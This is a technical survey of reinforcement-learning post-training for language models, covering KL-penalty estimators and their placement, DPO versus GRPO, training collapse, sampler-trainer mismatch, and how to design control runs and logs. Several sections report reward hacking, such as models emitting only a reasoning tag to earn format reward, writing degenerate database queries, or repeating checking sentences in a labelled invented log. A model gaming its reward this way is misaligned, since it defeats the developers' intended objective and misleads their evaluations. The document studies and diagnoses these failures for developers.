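The plan for accuracy and brevity treats brevity as a reward, but a second objective can also enter training in other ways. The developer therefore makes two separate choices: an algorithm, such as PPO or GRPO, and a route by which the second objective affects the updates. There are four common routes:

- A reward can measure anything that a program or another model can score, including length.
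- A loss term is a formula in the model's token probabilities, which the training program differentiates directly. A KL penalty can take this form. A word count cannot, because it depends only on which tokens the program sampled and has no gradient of its own.
- Preference pairs show which of two answers the model should favour.
- Training data gives the model examples to imitate that already have the desired quality.

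Published comparisons often change the algorithm and the route together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference.

### The KL penalty as a reward and as a loss term

The KL penalty produces different updates in the reward and in the loss, although the intended objective is the same:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own outputs. The forward version averages over the reference model's outputs. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible output, so training programs estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Let $\ell=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a sampled token. Three estimators are in use:

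$$K_1=\ell,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad K_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell$$

The estimators $K_1$ and $K_3$ equal the reverse KL divergence on average, but $K_2$ does not. GRPO normally uses $K_3$, which is never negative and varies less between samples than $K_1$.

When the penalty is part of the reward, the program treats the estimate $k$ as a fixed number and subtracts $\beta k$ from the score. When it is part of the loss, the program differentiates $k$. On average, the gradients of the penalty are

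$$\text{reward: }\ \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]\qquad\qquad \text{loss: }\ \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]$$

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the true gradient of the average of $k$ is the sum of two terms, because changing the parameters affects both which outputs the model samples and the value of $k$ for each output. Most training programs include only one of these terms.

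For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 while the reference model gives it 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to A's logit is 0.222. Because the gradient is positive, the penalty lowers A's probability towards the reference model's 0.5.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient in reward | Gradient in loss |
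|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| $K_2$ | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| $K_3$ | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Adding $K_1$ to the reward gives the correct gradient, but adding it to the loss has no effect on average. $K_2$ gives the correct gradient when added to the loss, although its value is wrong. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that adding $K_3$ to the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence. This differs from the intended penalty but still pulls the policy towards the reference.

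In this example, putting $K_3$ in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy already samples B less often than the reference does, so a correct penalty should give B a bonus. $K_1$ does this because it is negative for B. $K_3$ instead penalises B more than A, which makes B even rarer. If the two models' probabilities are swapped, $K_3$ pulls the policy toward the reference, but with a gradient of 0.047 instead of the correct 0.347. Reinforcement learning usually makes a policy more concentrated than its reference, so the harmful case is probably more common.

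Where the penalty is placed also matters for longer outputs. An early token can lead into a passage where the two models diverge strongly. A penalty in the reward counts that divergence against the early token too, whereas a separate loss term for each token does not. $K_2$ in the loss therefore gives the correct gradient for each next token but leaves out part of the gradient for the whole output.

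*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes an estimator with the value of $K_3$ and the gradient of $K_2$. A loss term affects training only through its gradient, so this estimator produces exactly the same updates as $K_2$. The benefit is a more accurate KL estimate in the training log.

Under GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales $K_1$ in the reward, just as it rescales a brevity bonus. If β is 0.01 and the total of $K_1$ over a rollout has a standard deviation of 2 within the group, the effective β is about 0.02 when half the answers are correct and 0.5 when all are. The penalty is therefore 25 times as strong on the prompts the model has mastered. Putting the penalty in the loss instead of the reward avoids this.

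### Testing the placements

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems using RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others for the same prompt. They kept the task reward and algorithm fixed and changed only the KL term, so their comparison isolates the second objective. They used five rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens per prompt and three seeds for the final evaluations.

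| KL term | Correct gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in reward | yes | stable |
| $K_1$ in loss | no | unstable |
| $K_3$ in reward | no | collapsed |
| $K_3$ in loss | no | stable |

The collapse with $K_3$ in the reward is what we would expect from the two-token example. $K_1$ in the loss adds noise. Its gradient is zero on average, so it applies no net penalty, but each sampled token still contributes a push of size β. With Qwen, training was unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1 but not at 0.05 or 0.3. With Llama, it was unstable at all of these values except 0.1. Noise that grows with β would not produce this pattern by itself, so chance probably played a part.

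The models trained with $K_1$ in the reward scored best, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data. Training with $K_3$ in the loss was stable despite its incorrect gradient. The study did not include $K_2$.

These results apply when the current policy generates the rollouts. If the program makes several updates from one batch, or generates rollouts with an older copy of the model, none of the four settings has a correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that $K_2$ in the loss also becomes biased in these cases, though generally less than the others. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty could still stabilise training in their experiments with older rollouts.

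### Whether to use a KL penalty at all

A correctly implemented KL penalty can still limit learning. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with images, with and without a penalty for moving away from the initial model. The ratio of the trained model's score to the initial model's, averaged across benchmarks, was 1.11 without the penalty and 1.05 with it.

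The paper states that removing the penalty consistently improves performance, but the model with the penalty did better on two of the six benchmarks. More than 90% of the gap in the summary score comes from one benchmark, MathVision, where the model scored 28.3 without the penalty and 21.0 with it. The paper reports no repeated runs, so these results are weak evidence against the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the KL penalty with a different loss term. Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the policy gradient itself:

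$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the average reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. The idea is that reward hacking often exploits a narrow peak in the reward, where a small change in the output greatly changes the score. Penalising large gradients steers training towards flatter regions, where a learned reward is more likely to be accurate.

The program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and calculates the gradient again from the same rollouts. The difference between the two gradients gives the correction. This raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the rollouts takes 7.4 seconds.

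The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. "Rules" combines a correctness reward computed by a program with a format reward. "Judge" uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score correctness instead.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
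| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The results for the smaller model are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 3.8 points. All runs used Dr. GRPO, and the reward was the same within each column, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

The KL penalty lowered accuracy when a program checked the answers and raised it when a judge did, probably because staying near the initial model helps more when the reward is easier to exploit. With trained reward models, the penalty also raised the share of answers preferred to a reference answer, from 44.2% to 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model, while gradient regularisation reached 59.2%.

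With the rule-based reward, the small model earned slightly less format reward under gradient regularisation but solved more problems. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as the regulariser keeping the model from focusing too much on the easier reward. The comparison supports the regulariser, but it cannot show how much harm the format reward did, because every rule-based run included it.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous outputs and a true reward that changes smoothly, but exact answers to mathematics problems meet neither assumption. The reward can also be flat in a wrong region, and the method might then favour that region.

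### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. It is meant to keep the model trying different outputs, and the original PPO paper includes it as an optional loss term. It is also a KL penalty in disguise. If the reference gives every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\log V-H(\pi_\theta)$$

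where $H$ is the entropy. Raising the entropy is therefore the same as pulling the policy towards random text, so the estimators have the same pitfalls. Differentiating $-\log\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token alone gives an average gradient of zero. Calculating the entropy over the whole vocabulary at each position avoids this.

When the entropy bonus is added to the reward, it also favours long outputs, because each token adds $-\beta\log\pi_\theta$, which is never negative. If β = 0.01 and $-\log\pi_\theta$ averages 0.5 per token, the bonus for a 1,000-token output is 5, five times the reward for a correct answer. A loss term averaged over tokens does not reward length in this way, but it can still lengthen outputs by making the end token less likely where an answer is finished.

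### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, usually from a fixed dataset. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The formula follows from the KL-penalised objective above, so it needs no separate KL penalty, reward model or value network.

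A second objective can enter DPO by changing which answer is preferred. For the group of four answers from the beginning, a length penalty with any weight above 0 and below 1.25 ranks them A, B, C, D. Every weight in that range produces the same pairs, so the developer cannot use it to adjust the tradeoff. The pairs also omit the size of each difference, so DPO treats a preference for the shorter of two correct answers, even if it is only 100 tokens shorter, the same way as a preference for a correct answer over a wrong one.

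The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely. The lost probability then goes to outputs outside the pair, which may be worse than both answers.

Ackermann and colleagues made the fairest comparison of DPO and GRPO among these studies. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, using preferences labelled by the same large reward model, which also judged the final summaries. GRPO beat DPO with every model.

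| Share of summaries preferred to the reference | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 62.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 82.5% |

The size of the lead depends heavily on the model. The experiment has only one objective, so it does not show which method handles a second one better.

Tanna and Jindal (2026) found in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* that DPO's results on medical questions depended on the base model. The table shows how often the output matched the reference answer on 500 questions. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to imitate the correct answers.

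| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% | collapsed |

DPO did worse than imitation with two models and better with Llama, which started out weakest. Three models with one DPO run each are too few to establish a pattern. Comparing DPO with GRPO changes both the algorithm and the reward, because GRPO used a sum of three rewards, while DPO used pairs of a correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong option.

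Tanna and Jindal report that DPO's training loss fell sharply, to 0.066 with Phi-3 and 0.030 with Qwen. They describe this as a sign of early reward hacking, but a low loss can also mean that the pairs were easy to tell apart. A loss of 0.030 means that σ in the formula was typically about 0.97, which is unsurprising if the rejected answer is an arbitrary wrong option.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) compared DPO with reward shaping and a variable KL penalty. In the paper's task, one person guides another across a map, but their maps differ. The model has to decide when to interrupt because the speakers may mean different landmarks. The second signal, friction, estimates the risk of such a misunderstanding.

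FAR, the reward-shaping method, adds friction to the reward. FTR trains the model to imitate a recorded response and adds a KL penalty with a weight of $1/(1+3F)$, where $F$ is the friction. Higher friction means a misunderstanding is more likely, so the penalty is weaker in those cases. DPO used friction only to choose its pairs, not as a training input. All the methods used 663 fixed examples instead of fresh rollouts.

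| Training | F1 score, three runs |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.298 ± 0.106 |
| FAR, reward shaping | 0.411 ± 0.023 |
| FTR, variable KL penalty | 0.430 ± 0.009 |

The F1 score combines the share of necessary interruptions the model makes with the share of its interruptions that are necessary. FAR and FTR were better and more consistent than DPO, but the untrained model already scored 0.410 with the same input, and 0.510 with five worked examples in its prompt. A model that interrupted every time would score 0.603, more than any of these, so the F1 score alone is a poor way to rank the methods.

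In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues kept each method fixed and removed part of the second signal, the component of friction that represents what each speaker believes the other means. The F1 score fell from 0.416 to 0.368 with FAR and from 0.417 to 0.400 with FTR, in one run each. These results support including that information, but they do not compare reward shaping with DPO.

They also tried a version of DPO with friction-weighted pairs, which failed. The main results suggest that this model always interrupted, but its F1 score in the per-run results is 0, as if it never interrupted.

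### Policy-gradient algorithms on a fixed reward

The *CPGD* study compared ten policy-gradient variants on the same mathematics problems, with the same reward and hyperparameters and no KL penalty towards the initial model. Four collapsed: GRPO, GRPO without clipping, RLOO and REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages over the whole batch.

Liu, Meng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the probability ratio in the loss. PPO's clipping does not limit that ratio when a token has a negative advantage and has become more likely. If the token's probability has grown fivefold since the rollout, the update pushes it down five times as hard, and a few such tokens can dominate the batch. Limiting the ratio to 3 in these cases prevented the collapse, which supports their explanation.

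Plain policy gradient has no ratio in its loss and remained stable, but its outputs shrank to almost nothing. Some contained only the opening reasoning tag, which Liu, Meng and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting the format reward. A developer looking only at the scores could easily miss this. The table gives accuracy on MMK12, the multiple-choice test closest to the training data, and OlympiadBench, which is harder.

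| Training | MMK12 | OlympiadBench | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 20.2 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 65.1 | 18.5 | 1.06 |
| Policy gradient | 65.9 | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| Policy gradient with clipping | 66.2 | 20.8 | 1.11 |
| CPGD | 65.3 | 21.4 | 1.11 |

CPGD adds clipping to the policy gradient, along with a small KL penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the rollouts. Clipping alone did equally well on the summary score, so the penalty had no visible benefit. The study compares algorithms on a fixed reward that always includes the format term, so it cannot show whether that term caused the short outputs. It also reports no repeated runs.

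*ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with DAPO for training a 4-billion-parameter model to write database queries that find products or emails. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that uses different clipping limits, averages the loss over tokens and skips prompts where every rollout has the same reward. The reward summed equally weighted terms for valid format, successful execution, a correct first result and brevity.

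On product searches, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 80.9% after 300 steps and DAPO's at 80.8% after 420. GRPO's accuracy began to fall after step 550 and dropped sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO's remained stable. On email searches, neither method degraded within 843 steps, and the peaks were 90.6% and 90.9%. The two methods' best checkpoints were therefore about equally accurate, but the choice between them mattered a great deal if training continued.

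*ProRetrieval* attributes GRPO's decline to degenerate queries that exploited the reward. That is plausible, since a short query that runs but finds the wrong product can earn up to 3 of the 4 points. The explanation for DAPO's stability is less convincing. The paper credits DAPO's clipping with limiting increases in probability, but DAPO's upper limit of 0.28 is looser than GRPO's 0.2, and only its lower limit of 0.1 is tighter. Several features changed at once and no runs were repeated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference. It also doesn't show the effect of adding a reward term, since all the runs used the same four rewards.

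A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 82.0% on product searches after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good examples. Another 400 steps of GRPO or DAPO did not improve that result.

The failures of PPO and GRPO in Tanna and Jindal's medical study are harder to interpret. PPO's loss exceeded 28.9 by step 31 in all four configurations they tried, with a batch size of 1. They attribute this to the value network, which had to estimate token advantages from one score per answer. They did not test this explanation with a larger batch, and they say the result applies to their setup rather than to PPO in general.

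GRPO collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B between steps 250 and 500 at three learning rates and two KL penalty strengths. Tanna and Jindal attribute this to the KL term in the loss, which they say has no average gradient when the rollouts come from an older policy. Shah and colleagues derive a zero average gradient only for $K_1$, and only when the rollouts come from the current policy, whereas GRPO normally uses $K_3$. Even if the term had no average effect, the result would be ordinary training without a KL penalty, which often works. A run with the penalty in the reward, or with no penalty, would have tested the explanation.

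The paper also states that the smaller models did not collapse under identical settings, but the learning rates differed: $10^{-5}$ for the smaller models and at most $5\times10^{-6}$ for Qwen.

One part of the medical study does isolate the effect of an added reward. It compares a reward that gives the language-model judge a weight of 0.9 with one that gives the judge 0.6 and a measure of overlap in medical concepts 0.3. With the added measure, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0% over three seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant with 500 test questions.

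The formula for the judge's reward is also flawed because it measures the judge's certainty rather than its score. An answer scored 0 out of 5 gets the same reward as one scored 5 with the same certainty. Concept overlap may have helped partly by correcting this.

### Whether one algorithm is best

These studies do not support a general ranking of algorithms. RLOO was stable in Shah and colleagues' runs with $K_1$ in the reward and collapsed in the *CPGD* study without a KL penalty, but the models, data and other settings also differed. GRPO matched DAPO's best accuracy and then declined on one of two datasets. DPO did worse than GRPO on summaries, while on medical questions it did better than imitation with one model and worse with two others. The studies that compare algorithms on a fixed reward mostly have one run per setting, and none removes the second reward to see whether the ranking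 changes.

The evidence on where to put a KL penalty is stronger, because the algebra predicts which placements will fail. In the accuracy and brevity run, a program checks the answers, so the developer could start without a KL penalty and keep the brevity bonus as a reward. If the outputs drift into unreadable text, the developer could add $K_3$ to the loss. This setup was stable in Shah and colleagues' tests, and the penalty isn't divided by the group's standard deviation. Using $K_2$ in the loss gives a more accurate gradient but would need a trial run first.

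## Setting up the comparison and the measurements

A run with an added reward can collapse for reasons unrelated to that reward. In the accuracy and brevity run, a developer who starts from ordinary GRPO changes the reward, the normalisation and the length of training, any of which could cause a failure. To find the cause, the developer needs a second run that differs only in the added term, and then further runs to check for chance and side effects.

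### The runs to compare

The basic control uses the same configuration and prompts, including any instructions about the auxiliary reward, but sets λ = 0. The program still calculates and logs the auxiliary reward to track how it changes when it isn't used for training.

| Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| λ = 0 | a failure that the task, data or algorithm produces anyway |
| Three values of λ, spanning a factor of ten or more | a failure peculiar to one badly chosen weight |
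| At least three seeds for each value | bad luck |
| Equal training budget | a failure that the control would also have reached with more training |
| Same λ, no division by the group's standard deviation | a failure that depends on normalisation |
| Added scores shuffled among a group's rollouts | a failure that any random variation in the reward would cause |

A harmful reward term does not always do more damage at a higher weight. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text simulation. At each step, the agent also predicted its next observation, and the added reward was λ times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. This resembles potential-based shaping, but the shaping theorem does not apply because the potential depends on the model's own predictions.

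At λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%. Many groups contained only failures, and in those groups dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. When Wang removed only that division, success returned to the level of the runs without the added reward. A developer who expected lower weights to do less damage might have wrongly concluded that the added reward was not the cause.

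Collapse can also depend on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to locate items on a screen, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model saw, their order and the sampling of rollouts. When Wang used the prediction signal as a loss term in an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three seeds led to collapse, while the third gave the best result of any run with that signal. If a setting collapses in a third of runs, there is about a 30% chance that three runs will all avoid collapse.

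Suppose three runs with the added term collapse and three without it survive. If the term had no effect, three collapses among six runs would all occur in the runs with the term 1 time in 20. If only two of those three runs collapse, the chance is 1 in 5, which is weak evidence. Testing three weights for the term with three seeds each can give stronger evidence. If all nine runs collapse and the three controls survive, chance alone would produce that split 1 time in 220.

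Small differences in accuracy are harder to establish than differences in length. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a new method beat GRPO by 1 point on one seed and lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points on the other two. *QLPO* (2026) tested a length-aware method on a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The method's accuracy was 43.4% and GRPO's was 43.0%, a gap smaller than either standard deviation (0.6 and 0.7 points). Average length was 1,071 tokens for the method and 2,095 for GRPO, a gap more than four times either standard deviation (182 and 245 tokens).

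*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the same contrast when fine-tuning a larger model. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, but average reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The spread was much smaller in *WinDOM*, at 0.4 to 0.9 points, so a developer has to measure it for each setup.

An equal budget means the same number of prompts, rollouts and updates. *EchoRL* (2026) varied the weight of an auxiliary loss while keeping the data, seeds, rollout budget and optimiser settings fixed. Average performance was best at a weight of 0.001 and clearly worse at 0.1. With a brevity reward, runs with the same number of updates still generate different numbers of tokens, so the log should include both counts.

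An auxiliary loss also adds training updates, and their effect can be mistaken for a benefit of the loss's particular targets. When Wang trained a model to reproduce the true next observation, success was 68.6% on one seed and 57.9% on another. With shuffled or random targets, it averaged 78.8% on the first seed and was 67.9% on the second. The extra updates may have helped, but there was no sign that the correct targets did.

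Even four values of λ with three seeds each require 12 runs. A smaller model makes this practical but may fail differently from a larger one. In Wang's experiments, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved before they collapsed, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model did not.

### Collapse with a single reward

Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix real software bugs. The reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and outputs shrank to about four tokens. If the reward had included a brevity term, most developers would have blamed that term.

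Verma suggests that the model turned to short, safe outputs because it could not fix the bugs. However, short and long failures both earned 0, so the updates must have come from the few groups that contained a success. Verma also blames clipping, which limited how much the probability of unlikely tokens could rise.

Five later versions were meant to prevent the collapse. Most made several changes at once, according to the book's table, although the book presents them as one change per version. The first added a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, a method for slowing the loss of entropy. The last changed the learning rate and its schedule, the Clip-Cov setting, the KL penalty and the turn limit. It remained stable to step 146 but did not learn to fix meaningfully more bugs. These runs show that a combination of changes can prevent the collapse, but not which change was responsible.

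An added reward can even help. In another of Verma's projects, a search agent collapsed when trained on answer quality alone but did not collapse when trained with several rewards.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems run the model in two programs. A fast sampler generates the rollouts, and a trainer calculates the gradients. Their arithmetic differs slightly, for example in the order of additions, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights.

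Let $q$ be the sampler's probability for a token when it generated the rollout, $p$ the trainer's probability with the same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ the trainer's probability after further updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios, whose product is the total change:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{p}\cdot\frac{p}{q}$$

PPO clips the update ratio, $\pi_\theta/p$. The mismatch ratio, $p/q$, measures the disagreement between the two programs, which clipping does not address.

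*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether a mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities can by itself cause training to collapse. It compares a standard sampler with VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and changes nothing else. With the standard sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its AIME score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

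The usual warning signs can appear late. In a GRPO run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 during the first 650 steps, while the KL estimates stayed nearly flat. Those estimates used $\pi_\theta/p$, so they left out the mismatch. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the update before the optimiser applies it, spiked only later.

Mismatch is often worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts a token uses. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured mismatch as the standard deviation of $p/q$. This standard deviation rose by 88% in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and by 2% in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model over the same number of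 steps, although the training data also differed.

They then took a setup where mismatch had not grown abnormally and multiplied the weight of unlikely tokens in the update by 1.2, 2 or 3. Mismatch grew in every case, faster with larger multipliers, and performance got worse. Random weights with the same average as before did not have this effect. In a separate comparison, tighter token-level clipping also made mismatch grow faster, although clipping is supposed to stabilise training.

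These results make it harder to identify the cause of the collapse. A process reward also changes how much individual tokens count, so it might increase mismatch, though Dong and colleagues did not test a process reward. If mismatch rises only when λ is above zero, the added term may cause the collapse by increasing mismatch. Repeating the run at the same λ with a matched sampler would test this.

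A few tokens with mismatched probabilities can be enough to start the problem. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), the Meituan LongCat Team describes training a model to answer questions about images, during which entropy rose sharply and the model began to write garbled text. Some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but only about 0.01 in the trainer, while the average difference for the other tokens was about 0.001. In a 1,000-token output, one such token raises the average difference only from 0.001 to 0.0014, so the log should include the maximum difference too. The problem was worst in long outputs, so an added reward that lengthens outputs could worsen the mismatch.

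Two methods that correct for mismatch by reweighting the update delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. The team then discarded every rollout that contained a token with a large probability difference, as well as rollouts with unusually high entropy. Training became stable, but this is weaker evidence that mismatch causes collapse than the VeXact comparison, because the entropy filter removes garbled text whatever its cause.

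*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch grows with optimisation and that adjusting the learning rate can control it. This is compatible with the VeXact results, since either exact probabilities or smaller updates could stop the growth. A run with a lower learning rate is also easier to set up than one with a new sampler.

### Too many updates from old rollouts

The update ratio moves away from 1 when the trainer makes many updates from one batch of rollouts. GRPO often makes about four updates per batch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) tested 1,024. With standard clipping, the paper's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model levelled off at a lower accuracy. When ratios from 0 to 5 were allowed, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. The average ratio for tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply in runs that collapsed and stayed near 1 in stable runs.

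To find the harmful updates, they looked for tokens with negative advantages whose probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its original value. The collapse still happened when they left these tokens out of the update, but not when they left out the tokens that came after them.

Suppose one token has a ratio of 0.0001 and the others have ratios near 1. The current model is then about 10,000 times less likely than the old model to write the text before any later token. GRPO still gives each later token a weight near 1, so it keeps training the model on continuations of text that the model would almost never write.

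Discarding every negative-advantage rollout that contained such a token kept training stable. Average accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO on four of five models. A developer who suspects this cause can generate fresh rollouts more often while leaving λ unchanged.

### What to log

Every run, including the control, should record:

- The main and auxiliary rewards separately, with the average and the spread within groups for each.
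- The truncation rate, and the lengths of finished and truncated outputs separately.
- Repetition, for example the share of 20-token sequences that occur more than once in an output.
- Entropy, and the gradient norm before any clipping. If the program caps the norm at 1, a spike to 50 appears as 1 in a log taken afterwards.
- The average and largest probability differences between sampler and trainer, and the average update ratio for negative-advantage tokens.
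- A quality measure absent from the reward, calculated on held-out prompts.

Two opposite problems can offset each other in the average output length. If finished outputs shrink from 500 to 350 tokens while 2% of outputs start running to an 8,000-token limit, the average changes only from 500 to 503.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward rises, main reward and outside quality fall | The model exploits the added term | Read the rollouts with the highest added reward |
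| Both rewards rise, outside quality falls | The model exploits the main reward, or training and test prompts differ | Compare the prompt formats and score the same rollouts both ways |
| More truncation, finished length steady | Some outputs no longer end | Read the truncated outputs |
| Finished length and accuracy both fall | The model leaves out necessary work | Compare with λ = 0 |
| Reward spread within groups approaches zero | Most groups all pass or all fail | Count these groups and change the prompts |
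| Entropy falls, outside quality rises | Ordinary learning | Continue |
| Entropy falls, outputs become alike, outside quality falls | Collapse onto a few outputs | Check the learning rate and clipping |
| Entropy, gradient norm and sampler-trainer differences rise, text becomes garbled | Mismatch | Use a matched sampler |
| Update ratio falls on negative-advantage tokens | Rollouts are too old | Make fewer updates per batch |

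These patterns suggest a possible explanation, and the control runs test it. For short outputs, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* gives numerical thresholds for length and accuracy.

Verma reports that most failures show up in such measurements 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and recommends setting limits in advance, such as entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps. But an entropy limit stopped one of Verma's best runs near step 50, when its validation score was 0.586. After Verma resumed the run, the score reached 0.653 by step 70. Developers should therefore check held-out quality before stopping a run because of low entropy.

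In a held-out test, Wang's warning rule, based on the variation of the added reward within groups, detected all three collapses 13 to 73 steps early. It gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs.

### A diagnosis from an invented log

The following numbers are invented. A model solves math problems, and a second reward from 0 to 1 increases with the number of sentences that check an earlier step. One run uses λ = 0 and the other uses λ = 0.5. Truncated answers count as wrong.

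| Measurement | λ = 0, step 200 | λ = 0, step 300 | λ = 0.5, step 200 | λ = 0.5, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in training | 58% | 60% | 55% | 41% |
| Checking reward | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Total reward | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Held-out accuracy | 55% | 56% | 53% | 39% |
| Truncated | 1% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| Tokens per finished output | 640 | 650 | 980 | 1,300 |
| Repeated sequences | 2% | 2% | 9% | 31% |
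| Entropy | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Gradient norm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Largest sampler-trainer difference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With λ = 0.5, total reward barely changes between steps 200 and 300 because the model loses 0.14 points of main reward and gains 0.13 from the checking term. Logging only the total would therefore hide the failure.

Truncation explains only part of the lost accuracy. Accuracy among finished answers also falls, from 57% to 48%. If it had stayed at 57%, the higher truncation rate would have reduced overall accuracy to about 49%, not 41%.

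The gradient norm and sampler-trainer difference are close to those in the control run, which makes mismatch unlikely. Entropy falls slightly in both runs. The best explanation is that the model repeats checks to collect the added reward, and the developer can confirm this by reading the rollouts.

However, two runs cannot rule out chance. If half of all runs failed regardless of λ, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the run with the added term failed and the control did not. The developer should add two seeds for each setting, then test λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.15. If the failure is just as severe at 0.05, the developer should next try a run without dividing by the standard deviation.

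Shuffling the checking scores within each group keeps their spread but breaks the link between a rollout's checks and its reward. If the shuffled runs train normally, the failure depends on the model being able to earn the reward by adding checks. If they fail too, noise or normalisation is a better explanation.

If the control had also dropped to 41%, and the largest difference between sampler and trainer had been 0.4 in both runs, sampler-trainer mismatch would be the first cause to investigate. Removing the checking reward would probably not fix the problem.

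### Choosing a checkpoint before the decline

The invented run has a usable checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, at step 200. Its held-out accuracy is 14 points higher than the run's accuracy at step 300, but 2 points lower than the control's at step 200. Choosing this checkpoint avoids most of the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the added reward improved accuracy.

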